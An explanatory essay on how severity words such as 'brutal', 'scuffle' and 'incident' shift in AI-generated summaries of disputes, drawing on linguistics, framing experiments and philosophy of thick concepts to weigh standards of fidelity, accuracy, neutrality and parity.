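# Severity words in AI-generated summaries of disputes

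## Words that grade how bad something was

A severity word is a word or phrase that conveys how bad an act or event was, such as "minor", "serious", "brutal" or "massacre". Anyone who reports a dispute has to use some, because even a plain noun like "incident" or "attack" implies how bad the event was. People now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense news stories, complaints, hearing transcripts and court files into a few sentences that omit most of the original wording. Researchers can measure whether these summaries preserve the strength of the wording (how severe readers take a description to be), and whether they do so equally for both sides. Deciding what a fair summary would look like is a separate and harder task.

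### The port dispute

Suppose guards and pickets clash at a port gate. Fourteen people are injured, two with fractures. The union calls it a "brutal attack" and the company a "regrettable scuffle". An inspectorate investigates and finds that three guards used "excessive force". A reporter covers all of this in a long article, and three people each have to summarize the article in one sentence.

One AI-generated summary reads: "Fourteen people suffered injuries, two of them fractures, in what the union called a brutal attack by port guards on pickets." Readers will picture guards attacking strikers, but the summary gives only the union's account and omits an inspectorate's narrower finding.

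A colleague writes: "A scuffle between guards and pickets at the port, regrettable in the company's view, left 14 people with injuries." Readers picture some shoving. The sentence omits the fractures and drops the quotation marks that the article put around "scuffle", so the company's word reads as the colleague's own description.

The last writer's version is "An inspectorate found that three guards used excessive force in a clash with pickets at the port that left 14 people injured." This has the authority of an official finding and confines the blame to three guards, but it leaves out both parties' views of the event.

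None of the three sentences contains a wrong number or an invented event, so an editor checking for factual errors would probably pass them all.

### Scales and degree modifiers

Linguists usually treat words of degree as points on an ordered scale. A test set by Wilkinson and Oates, which *How Large Are Lions?* (2019) reproduces, has eight words for size, from "minuscule" and "tiny" to "enormous" and "gigantic". *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021) separates scalar adjectives, such as "brutal", which express intensity, from relational ones, such as "maritime" in "maritime union", which mostly add descriptive content and don't belong on such a scale.

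Stronger words on a scale imply the weaker ones. Anything wonderful is also good, and any brutal act is also violent, but the reverse does not hold. Replacing a word in a true summary with a weaker one therefore keeps the summary true, while using a stronger one adds a claim. A fact-checker who looks only for unsupported statements will catch "brutal" where the source had "violent", but will miss "violent" where the source had "brutal". The weaker word can still mislead, because readers often take it as a sign that the stronger one did not apply.

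The phrase "but not" can show which of two words is stronger, because "good but not awesome" is ordinary English while "awesome but not good" is close to nonsense. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) applies this test to language models, using 34 sentence patterns from earlier work by de Melo and Bansal. It compares the perplexity of the two orders, which is low when a model assigns the words high probability. If the sensible order has the lower perplexity, the model counts as encoding the ranking. A model could pass this test of word knowledge and still write "violent" in place of "brutal" in a summary.

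Nouns for disputes, such as "incident", "scuffle", "clash" and "attack", fit the scheme less well because they differ in more than severity. Changing "scuffle" to "attack" also implies that one side started it, since an attack has an attacker and a scuffle has only participants. *The Relative Power of Negativity* (Liebrecht, Hustinx and van Mulken, 2019) separates changes of style, as from "good" to "fantastic", from changes of content, as from injury to death, and the change from "scuffle" to "attack" is partly each.

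Writers can also put a degree modifier, a word that changes the strength of another, in front of the main word. The classification that linguists cite most often, from the 1985 grammar by Quirk, Greenbaum, Leech and Svartvik, includes amplifiers, which strengthen a description, and downtoners, which weaken it. *intensifier の分類* (2020), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, includes the grammar's word lists.

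| Group | Class | Members | A use in the port dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | Maximizers | completely, utterly, extremely | "utterly unprovoked" |
| Amplifiers | Boosters | deeply, severely, violently | "deeply regrettable" |
| Downtoners | Approximators | almost, nearly, virtually | "almost a riot" |
| Downtoners | Compromisers | rather, sort of, more or less | "rather rough" |
| Downtoners | Diminishers | slightly, somewhat, a bit | "slightly excessive" |
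| Downtoners | Minimizers | barely, hardly, scarcely | "hardly an attack" |

The classes overlap. "Quite" is a maximizer in "quite empty" and a compromiser in "quite cold". "Kind of" is a compromiser in Quirk's list, but *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) classes it as an approximator. "Violently" is a bigger problem for anyone studying disputes, because it only adds degree in "violently opposed" but describes what the guards did in "violently removed". A program that counts words from a list cannot distinguish these uses.

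How much does a modifier add? Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs multiply the psychological value of the words they attach to, and found support for this in data from a study by Mosier. The better-known statement is Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*. In symbols:

strength("very violent") ≈ *c* × strength("violent")

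Here strength is measured from a neutral point, and *c* is the adverb's multiplier, above 1 for an amplifier and below 1 for a downtoner. Suppose, for illustration, that "rough" has a strength of 2, "brutal" has a strength of 6, and "very" has a multiplier of 1.3. Deleting "very" then lowers "very rough" by 0.6 points and "very brutal" by 1.8, so the same edit softens the summary more for the side whose conduct the source describes more harshly.

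The multiplier is only a rough guide. *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers* (Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh, 1995) reports that the effects did not follow the multiplicative pattern when each participant judged several phrases. It also cites earlier research in which intensifiers often made little difference when each participant saw only one version. Nouwen's *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification* cites the same finding as a reason to suspect that words like "very" have little meaning of their own. Readers normally see only one version of a summary, so a lost "very" may matter less than the multiplier implies.

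Liebrecht and colleagues report results that support the same conclusion. In their second experiment, 90 Dutch speakers read short dialogues and rated how strongly worded an opinion was, on a scale from −10 to +10. Ignoring the sign, plain negative words such as "nasty" averaged 4.64, and the same words with an intensifier such as "very" averaged 6.56, a factor of about 1.4. Positive words averaged 3.59 without an intensifier and 5.73 with one, a factor of about 1.6. If intensifiers multiplied strength by a fixed amount, the two factors would be the same, though the top of the scale may have held the negative ratings down. The opinions concerned things like restaurant food and paintings, and every participant rated every kind of phrase. The phrases would probably rank in the same order in descriptions of violence, but the size of the differences may well change.

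Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, propose that "expensive" means "above a certain price", with context fixing the price, and that an intensifier adds nothing to the literal meaning. On their account, listeners infer a higher threshold because the speaker took the trouble to use a longer or rarer word. When 29 people guessed the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with 40 different intensifiers, longer and rarer words did produce higher guesses, but length and frequency together explained only about 1.5% of the variation. If something similar holds for severity, a summariser that replaces "outrageously" with "very" to save space also makes the conduct sound slightly less bad.

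### Words that do more than grade

Liebrecht and colleagues also tested intensifiers that have a meaning of their own, such as "disgustingly". These raised the average for negative words to 8.59, well above the "very" group. Nouwen's examples show why. Calling someone "disgustingly nice" expresses some disgust, but calling someone "terribly nice" doesn't imply anything terrible, because "terribly" now only marks degree.

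Many of the words used in disputes are thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) contrasts thin words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" with thick ones such as "kind", "selfish" and "cruel", which also convey a good deal about what the person did or was like. Calling the guards "brutal" condemns them and also conveys that they were savage or pitiless. Philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the condemnation, and the answer affects what a neutral summary could be. A summary that replaces "brutal" with "very bad" might keep the strength of the criticism but lose most of what the union was alleging.

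Other severity words have a legal definition. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, a person commits genocide by killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or by certain other acts against them, with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. A massacre without that intent is not genocide, however many people die, and forcibly transferring a group's children with that intent can be genocide even if nobody dies. A writer who replaces "genocide" with "mass killing" to sound calmer therefore removes an allegation about intent. On a much smaller scale, "excessive force" also has a specific meaning in the port dispute. The inspectorate compared what three guards did with what the situation allowed, and replacing the term with "brutality" or "heavy-handedness" loses that comparison.

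Hedges such as "may", "appears to" and "allegedly" lower the writer's commitment to a claim rather than grade how bad something was. Linguists often also call "sort of" and "somewhat" hedges, but it helps to keep the two kinds apart, because "somewhat brutal" describes a milder act than "brutal" does, while "allegedly brutal" describes an equally bad act but commits the writer less to the claim.

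Attributing a claim or judgement to someone usually takes a reporting verb, which can carry an opinion of its own. Oxford University Press' *verbs to avoid for attribution* tells journalism students that "claimed" casts doubt on a speaker's remarks and that "admitted" implies a concession or a confession. "The union said the guards attacked; the company claimed it was a scuffle" therefore favours the union. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* accepts "claimed" for something that nobody has verified and rates "said" as more neutral than "stated", whereas *The reporting verbs and bias in the press* (2000) puts "stated" among the more neutral verbs, "claimed" and "professed" among the negative ones, and "explained" and "pointed out" among the positive. "Said" is the safe choice for both parties, and using the same verb for both probably matters more than which verb it is.

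### Severity, certainty and attribution

A summary can change how bad an act seems, how certain that judgement seems, and who appears to have made it. People who complain of "biased wording" often treat these as one problem, but a summary can change any of them without changing the others. For example, it could change any one of the three in this sentence, which is faithful to the article: "According to the inspectorate, three guards used excessive force."

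A summary can misreport the sentence "According to the inspectorate, three guards used excessive force" by changing its severity, certainty or attribution. Replacing "excessive" with "brutal" describes worse conduct with the same source and confidence. Replacing "used" with "may have used" turns a finding into a suspicion. Replacing "the inspectorate" with "the union" attributes the same charge, in the same tone, to an interested party. A reviewer who checked only for harsher or milder adjectives would miss the second and third changes.

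The three often change together. If a summary omits "according to the inspectorate", the sentence becomes "Three guards used excessive force." The judgement is now the summariser's, and it sounds more settled because readers no longer see that somebody had to reach it.

A few kinds of edit, most of them small, produce these shifts. A summariser can replace a word ("attack" becomes "incident"), delete one ("a brutal attack" becomes "an attack") or add one ("a clash" becomes "a violent clash"). Liebrecht and colleagues offer a useful test for such edits, in which an element intensifies an evaluation if removing or replacing it weakens the evaluation. A summariser can also drop the attribution, turning "what the union called a brutal attack" into "a brutal attack", which states the union's description as fact.

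A summary can also change how bad an event sounds by keeping one quotation and dropping another. If it keeps "brutal attack", correctly credited to the union, but omits "regrettable scuffle", it gives a much harsher account of the guards than the article did. This is the hardest of these edits to catch, because someone comparing the summary with the article phrase by phrase would find nothing to correct.

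### How a language model comes to write a summary

Developers usually train a model for this work in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. It learns which words tend to accompany which events, including the habits of newspapers, court reports and press releases. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, such as texts with summaries. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores well.

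No stage of training has a target for the strength of wording unless developers add one. A model's choice between "clash" and "attack" comes from word patterns in the pretraining text, the style of the example summaries and the preferences of the people who compared outputs, and these may favor different words.

A trained model may not keep fine degrees apart either. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and recorded the share of time the model then allotted. Ten such words produced only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "moderately" to 45%. Tabach leaves open whether the pull towards the midpoint comes from the training text, from an RLHF process that rewards moderate answers or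 from something else. Tabach's ranking of the ten words was not checked against human judgements, and dividing up working hours is very different from describing injuries at a port gate. The experiment is a reason to test summaries directly for lost distinctions of degree.

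## What stronger or weaker wording does to readers

A summary that turns a "brutal attack" into an "incident" matters mainly because readers may come away with a different idea of what happened or who was to blame. Psychologists and political scientists use the term "framing effects" for changes in people's judgements or choices that come from how something is presented. Most of the experiments relevant to AI summaries used health controversies, shopping or a story about public administration, and most changed whole texts. An old study of car crashes comes closest to isolating the effect of one word.

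### Same facts or different facts

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Participants imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Both descriptions refer to the same outcome, so only the wording could have changed the choice. Researchers call this kind of rewording equivalence framing.

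*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a broader account, in which writers select some aspects of a situation and make them prominent, favouring a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it and what anyone should do about it. This is emphasis framing, and it gives readers different facts, as when the summary of the port dispute mentions a "scuffle" and omits the fractures.

Whether changing a severity word counts as equivalence framing depends on how strictly one takes "the same facts". *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes equivalence frames as presenting the same facts in more positive or more negative terms. By that test, calling the same shove "rough" or "brutal" is equivalence framing. The disease problem meets a stricter standard, because neither description can be true while the other is false. "Violent" and "brutal" fail that standard, as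 do "scuffle" and "attack", because the stronger word in each pair adds a claim. A strict equivalence frame for the port dispute would be something like "14 of the 60 people at the gate were injured" against "46 of the 60 escaped injury".

Most changes of severity word are therefore mixed cases, which affects how to interpret the experiments. Choosing differently because the wording is "saved" rather than "die" is a mistake, or at least inconsistent. But a reader who thinks worse of the guards after reading "brutal" may be reasoning well from a claim that should not have been in the summary.

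### One verb and a car crash

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars were going. The question used a different verb for the collision in each of five groups of nine students. One group, for example, was asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other.

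| Verb in the question | Average speed estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| smashed into | 40.5 |
| collided with | 39.3 |
| bumped into | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

The students' speed estimates were more than a quarter higher when the question used "smashed" than when it used "contacted", even though the films were the same. The students were poor judges of speed. On average, they estimated about 38 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph, roughly the same as for crashes staged at 40. A verb probably has the most influence when people have little other information, and the roughness of a scuffle is at least as hard to judge as the speed of a car.

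The result has two possible explanations. The verb might have swayed the answer of a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph without changing the student's memory. Or it might have altered the memory itself, so that the crash seemed worse. To test these explanations, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a multiple-car crash. They used "smashed" when asking 50 of the students about the speed and "hit" when asking another 50, and did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. The average estimates were 10.5 mph for "smashed" and 8.0 for "hit". A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the 50 in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

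Loftus and Palmer concluded that people merge what they saw with what they pick up afterwards, including from the wording of a question. Most students in every group still answered correctly about the glass. The verbs differ in content as well as degree. Things that smash tend to break, so broken glass is a sensible inference from "smashed", just as an aggressor is a sensible inference from "attack".

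The effect may be larger in a summary of the port dispute, because the students had watched the crash, while readers of a summary have usually seen nothing and have no memory to compare with the word. But a summary normally contains other facts, such as 14 injuries and two fractures, which limit how mild or terrible the event can seem. Nine students per verb is also a very small sample by current standards, so the order of the five verbs is less certain than the gap between the two ends of the list.

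Later work with AI has extended the finding about memory more than it has retested the verbs. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) builds on Loftus and Palmer to study chatbots that interview witnesses. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* describes an experiment of this type, in which people watched footage of an armed robbery and some then answered misleading questions, such as whether there was a security camera near where the robbers parked their car. About a third of those people later recalled the robbers arriving by car, though there was no car. That question introduced a false fact, which goes well beyond choosing a strong verb.

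Misleading summaries have had mixed effects on memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports a 2025 experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than people who read an honest one, but the difference could have been chance. Talking to a misleading chatbot produced more false memories. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Errors in an AI-generated police report then impaired their memory of it. This report also got facts wrong, so the result is only indirect evidence about summaries whose only error is a poorly chosen severity word.

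### Summaries that take a side

Experiments on attitudes have used larger samples and texts more like those people read online. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o under instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information to the page, so the experiment was a fairly pure test of emphasis framing.

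On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.40. These effects are 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call small. But readers of the two kinds of summary ended up about 0.77 points apart after seeing the same search results. Two summaries of a port dispute would differ in much the same way if one quoted only the union and the other only the company.

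The harm summaries also shifted what people intended to do (by 0.21 standard deviations) and which policies they supported (by 0.23), while the benefit summaries had no reliable effect on either. However, when Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, they found no reliable difference in persuasive effect. Benefit summaries moved people more when the topic was unfamiliar. This is a reason for concern about disputes, since someone who reads a one-sentence summary of a clash at a port may know nothing else about it. The effect could be weaker for disputes, though, because people may hold firmer views about strikes than about sweeteners.

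In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the order in which people read AI summaries and customer reviews. Their 278 participants rated four products sold on Amazon (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) three times: after reading the product's description, after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's own AI summaries by hand to make positive and negative versions, so that autofocus described as "fast" in one version was "slow" in the other.

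On average, attitudes moved towards the summary by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and willingness to buy by 0.61. The size of the shift varied widely. For someone with a typical earlier rating, the model Wang and colleagues fitted implies that a negative summary shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.6 when it came after them. For a positive summary, the figures are about 0.3 and 0.2. In roughly half of all cases, the summary did not change the person's attitude rating.

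The order effect matters for disputes because readers nearly always see the summary first and often read nothing after it. The effect is probably smaller for severity words, since changing "violent" to "brutal" strengthens a claim, whereas changing "fast" to "slow" reverses it. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports a modest effect from a milder manipulation: people would pay 4.5% more for a product after reading a positively reframed summary of its reviews.

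Political arguments resemble the port dispute more than garbage bags do. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people AI summaries of simulated online discussions. According to Wang and colleagues, the summaries led readers to see polarized threads as balanced. A summary of a dispute could have a similar effect by describing both sides in equally mild words when the article described one side's conduct as much worse. Readers would then think both sides had behaved about equally badly.

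### Rewriting the news in stronger language

Khatiwada and colleagues varied the strength of the wording by having two models, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, rewrite news articles in either neutral or emotionally intense language. Each rewrite also presented either several perspectives or just one. For the main experiment they chose one of these articles, about American emergency managers who no longer counted on help from the federal disaster agency, FEMA. In the experiment, 180 people each read one of its four rewritten versions, 45 to a version, and another 45 read the original.

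The intense versions made readers feel worse than the original did. Average disgust rose from 2.62 to 3.36 on a five-point scale, whether or not the article gave more than one perspective. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 among readers of the intense, one-sided version. Anger rose too, but not reliably. The version people read accounted for about 6% of the variation in disgust and 4% in anxiety.

Comparing the two balanced rewrites isolates the change in language better than comparing them with the original, because a journalist wrote the original and a model wrote both rewrites. The gap in disgust between the rewrites was only 0.29 points (3.36 against 3.07), and Khatiwada and colleagues do not report it as reliable. Even these rewrites differed in more than their adjectives. The models tended to keep or amplify direct quotations in the intense versions and to describe harm in more personal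 terms, and they often dropped quotations from the neutral ones.

The sample was also too small to settle much. With 45 readers per version, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, over twice the effect Xu and colleagues found for entire one-sided summaries. The answers may also be unreliable. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of 225 written responses as off-topic, copied, apparently AI-generated or otherwise unusable, but kept the same people's ratings.

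None of these experiments on AI-written text changed only a single severity word. The evidence on single words comes from Loftus and Palmer's work on verbs and from ratings collected by Liebrecht and colleagues. The ratings show that adding one intensifier makes an opinion sound stronger, but not that it changes what a reader believes about an event. The evidence that AI summaries shift attitudes comes entirely from whole texts that selected different facts or made opposite claims.

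The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give people the same summary of the port dispute with "attack" in one version and "brutal attack" in the other, and ask how badly the guards behaved and what should happen to them. It would need a lot of readers. The number required in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

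*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.25, about the size that Xu and colleagues found, requires around 250 people per version. If one adjective has an effect of 0.1, detecting it requires almost 1,600 per version. An effect that small would hardly matter for any single reader, but it could matter for a summary that a popular chatbot or search engine shows to millions.

### Whether readers discount strong words

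Stronger wording may not matter much, because readers know that people in disputes exaggerate. Anyone who sees "brutal attack" in a union leaflet will allow for the union's interest, and may trust the union less for using the phrase. Research on persuasion partly supports this objection. According to language expectancy theory, which Michael Burgoon and colleagues developed, audiences expect different sorts of speakers to talk with different degrees of force, and a speaker who violates those expectations in an unwelcome way becomes less persuasive. Highly credible speakers can use intense language without becoming less persuasive, while those with little credibility do better with mild language.

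On this theory, "brutal" should help an inspectorate more than it helps a union. The word's effect in an AI summary would depend on who readers think is speaking and how much they trust that speaker. If the summary says "what the union called a brutal attack", readers can discount the phrase as they would in a leaflet. If the summary omits the attribution, readers lack the information to do so, and the word has whatever credibility they give the AI system.

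Xu and colleagues found that harm summaries had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who generally trusted AI, and that benefit summaries had more effect on these people's attitudes and intentions. Readers trusted the harm summaries no less than the benefit summaries and rated the harm summaries as more useful, possibly because a warning seems more candid than a recommendation.

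Khatiwada and colleagues also found little sign that readers discount strong wording. Before readers learned that a model had altered the article, they gave the intense versions average trust ratings of 5.44 and 5.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.38 for the original. They rated the intense, balanced version as somewhat more biased than the neutral, balanced one (5.36 against 4.80), but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. So readers may notice strong language without trusting the article less, although a study of this size could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

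Average trust fell slightly, by 0.26 points or about 0.2 standard deviations, after Khatiwada and colleagues told readers that AI had rewritten the article and showed them the original. The paper's abstract says that disclosure modestly improved trust and that intense language lowered it, but the ratings in the results section support neither claim.

Readers are better at discounting a summary when they can see what it summarizes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people whose AI summary and customer reviews disagreed moved further towards the reviews. They also said they found the reviews more helpful, though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so people's accounts of how much they rely on a summary are a poor guide to its effect. Asking people whether a summary of a dispute seems biased is also a problem because of what psychologists call the hostile media effect. Committed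 supporters of one side tend to see even balanced coverage as slanted against them, so a union member and a port manager could both complain about the same accurate sentence.

Discounting also protects readers much less against weak words than against strong ones. Readers may ask who called something "brutal", but "incident" sounds careful, and those who have not seen the article have no reason to suspect that it replaced a stronger word. If that is right, softened summaries could mislead people less noticeably than exaggerated ones, even when the change in strength is the same size.

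Some readers would be comfortable with softer wording if they had asked for it. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants to imagine turning on a feature that made news about war, terrorism or discrimination less distressing without altering the facts. About 29% said they would be comfortable relying on such summaries, another 34% would be if the summaries were clearly labelled, and 25% wanted human oversight. Only 9% were not comfortable with the idea. The premise was that a model can soften the language without altering the facts. That is easier with "horrific", which mainly expresses a judgment, than with "massacre", which also tells readers that many people were killed.

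## What would make a severity word fair

A reader who has asked for less distressing news may want a softer word than "massacre", while a lawyer preparing for a hearing will want the original. Measuring how much stronger or weaker the wording became therefore can't settle whether the change was fair, and people can disagree about fairness even when they agree on what changed. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had language models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator such as a witness or a historian. Other models judged whether each rewrite distorted the article and whether the narrator's perspective warranted the change. The three researchers then relabelled some cases themselves, including 18 where the models had agreed that there was a distortion but not on whether it was warranted. All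 three researchers gave the same label in only two of the 18. One considered 15 of the changes warranted, and another only two. All 18 were stories, and the researchers chose them because the models had disagreed, so people may well agree more often about ordinary summaries.

### Four standards

A severity word can be judged by at least four standards. To define them, let *w*(*a*) be the strength of the summary's wording for an act *a*, *s*(*a*) the strength of the source's wording, and *r*(*a*) the strength that the best available record of the event would justify, all on the same scale.

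The drift for an act *a* is *w*(*a*) − *s*(*a*). A faithful summary has zero drift for every act it mentions and credits each judgement to whoever made it in the source.

Accuracy means that *w*(*a*) = *r*(*a*). The best available record is the evidence and findings that a careful person could consult at the time, such as hospital records, camera footage and an inspectorate's report.

In a neutral summary, the summariser does not evaluate anyone's conduct but can quote or report other people's evaluations, however strong.

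Parity means that if acts *a* and *b* are alike in the respects that matter, *w*(*a*) = *w*(*b*), whoever did them.

These standards can give different results. Suppose that in the port dispute a guard also broke a picket's wrist with a baton, and a picket broke a guard's wrist with the pole of a placard. The reporter writes in the article that the guard "savagely beat" the picket and that the picket "caught" the guard with the pole. The inspectorate's report, which the summariser can also read, records one deliberate blow by each and includes the guard with the baton among the three who used excessive force.

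| Standard | A sentence that meets it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | "A guard savagely beat a picket and a picket caught a guard with a pole, and each victim has a broken wrist." |
| Accuracy | "A guard used excessive force in breaking a picket's wrist with a baton, and a picket deliberately struck a guard with a pole, breaking the guard's wrist." |
| Neutrality | "A guard hit a picket with a baton and a picket hit a guard with a pole, and each victim has a broken wrist." |
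| Parity | "A guard and a picket savagely beat each other, and each has a broken wrist." |

Parity alone can't exclude the bad sentence in the last row, because a summariser who calls every blow "contact" also treats both sides alike. An accurate summary has parity, because similar acts justify equally strong words, but a faithful summary has it only if the source does. Here the faithful sentence keeps the reporter's slant against the guard. Comparing the drift for the two sides would not reveal that slant, since the drift is zero for both.

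Parity also depends on which acts count as alike. The injuries match, but the company may argue that guards are entitled to use some force to keep a gate open, while the union may argue that a trained guard with a baton has less excuse than a picketer with a placard. Anyone applying the standard has to decide whether role, provocation and intent matter.

### The argument for neutral wording

Many people would choose neutrality without much thought, and there is a simple argument for doing so:

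1. Severity words express a judgement about the conduct they describe.
2. Someone who summarises a dispute should add no judgement to it.
3. So someone who summarises a dispute should use no severity words.

An article in Times Higher Education about the BBC's commitment to impartiality describes a similar position held by Max Weber, who famously advocated "value-free" social science. Weber accepted that values help determine which questions are worth studying. But he insisted that social scientists should not evaluate the people and institutions they study, which rules out evaluative terms such as "terrorist".

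The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. A summariser who writes that the union called the event a "brutal attack" reports the union's judgement without adding another. At most, the premises show that summarisers should not use severity words in their own voice. Whether that narrower rule is right depends on what readers lose when the words are removed and whether their replacements are free of judgement.

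### Removing the judgement and keeping the facts

"Brutal" is a thick term. It both judges and describes what the guards did, so deleting it would remove information about them. According to Vayrynen, the philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the label, characterized the use of such terms as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether "cruel" applies, for example, depends on what somebody did, and if it applies, people often have a reason to act.

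Separabilists hold that a word's description and evaluation are distinct components that can be separated, at least in principle. In the simplest version of this view, a neutral summariser can keep the description and drop the evaluation. R. M. Hare suggested something like this for "cruel". One could say that a person caused deep suffering and add that there was nothing wrong in it.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, objects that "causing deep suffering" covers the wrong acts to define "cruel." Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused great pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. "Used a lot of force" fails as a definition of "brutal" in the same way. A guard who drags an unconscious picket out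 of a burning hut might break the picket's rib without being brutal, while a guard who brutally torments a picket who has surrendered might leave no mark.

Putnam held that fact and value are entangled in such words. A historian who calls a monarch exceptionally cruel is describing the monarch, but nobody could use the word discerningly without being able to adopt, at least in imagination, the view that cruelty is bad. John McDowell similarly argued that an outsider who did not understand the evaluation could not work out which new cases people would apply the word to.

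Vayrynen points out that separabilists can accept much of this. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, for example, analyse a courageous act roughly as a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. This analysis keeps the description and the evaluation separate, but nobody can apply the word without knowing which aims are good. Millgram also rejects the distinction between fact and value, but he argues that philosophers often invoke the thick-concepts argument against it without ever having made that argument.

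A summariser doesn't need to wait for the debate about how "brutal" works to be settled. Even on an analysis like Elstein and Hurka's, no purely factual phrase covers the same acts as the thick term, so deleting "brutal" probably removes part of the account of what the guards did.

Vayrynen's own view is that the evaluation comes from how people normally use a thick term and is not part of its meaning. Someone can call a woman chaste and make clear that they take no position on whether chastity is good. A writer might be able to use "brutal" neutrally in the same way, but they would have to explain that they were doing so, and a one-sentence summary rarely has room for that.

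Adding "not" or "might" doesn't make a thick term neutral either. Vayrynen notes that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are also reluctant to say that someone isn't chaste, or to ask whether she is. At the port, "scab", an insult for somebody who works through a strike, would raise the same problem. "It is unclear whether any scabs crossed the picket line" accuses nobody, but still conveys contempt for people who cross it.

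However, a summary can use a severity word without deciding who was in the right. Putnam makes this point about "rude" in reply to Hare. A person can admit to having been rude but maintain that the other person deserved it, and this is worth saying only because rudeness normally counts against someone. The company could likewise concede that its guards were rough but argue that the pickets left them no choice, so a summary that calls the guards "rough" criticizes how they acted without settling the dispute.

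### Mild words also judge

The premise that a summariser should add no judgement is harder to deny, but it isn't a reason to prefer mild words. Calling a massacre an "incident" suggests that it was minor, which is also a judgement.

In a post on Cambridge Blog, a sociologist asks a question that goes back to Isaiah Berlin: which is the most objective statement about the Holocaust, that six million Jews "lost their lives", "were killed", or "were systematically murdered"? The sociologist says most people choose "lost their lives" because they equate objectivity with neutrality, but argues that "systematically murdered" is the most objective because it is the truest to what happened. All three statements are true, but the milder ones leave readers free to imagine accidents or deaths in battle.

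People mostly use "incident" for small events. A defender of neutral wording could reply that the word avoids judging severity, but readers can't see that intention in the word itself.

Berlin's example is a limited guide to disputes because no reasonable person contests the record of the Holocaust. The parties to a live dispute often disagree about the facts that would justify the stronger word, so a summariser who uses it has sided with one of them. The example shows that a mild word can distort, but it gives no reason to prefer the harsher word when the facts are uncertain.

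Park and colleagues' experiment suggests that asking a model for a neutral voice may not produce a neutral account. In stories told by a "neutral observer", one of their twelve narrators, the judging models flagged 42 unwarranted changes to how the story presented the perpetrator's part in events. Thirty-five reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, two increased it, and the other five had no clear direction. No other narrator was more lenient. But Park and colleagues found changes to who did what to whom much less often in summaries than in stories, so this is weak evidence about how a neutral summary would read.

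### Quoting the word or giving the particulars

A summary can avoid both "brutal" and "incident" by attributing the severity word to whoever used it, or by giving the details behind it, such as 14 injuries, two fractures and a baton. Details let readers judge for themselves, and neither party can easily call them slanted.

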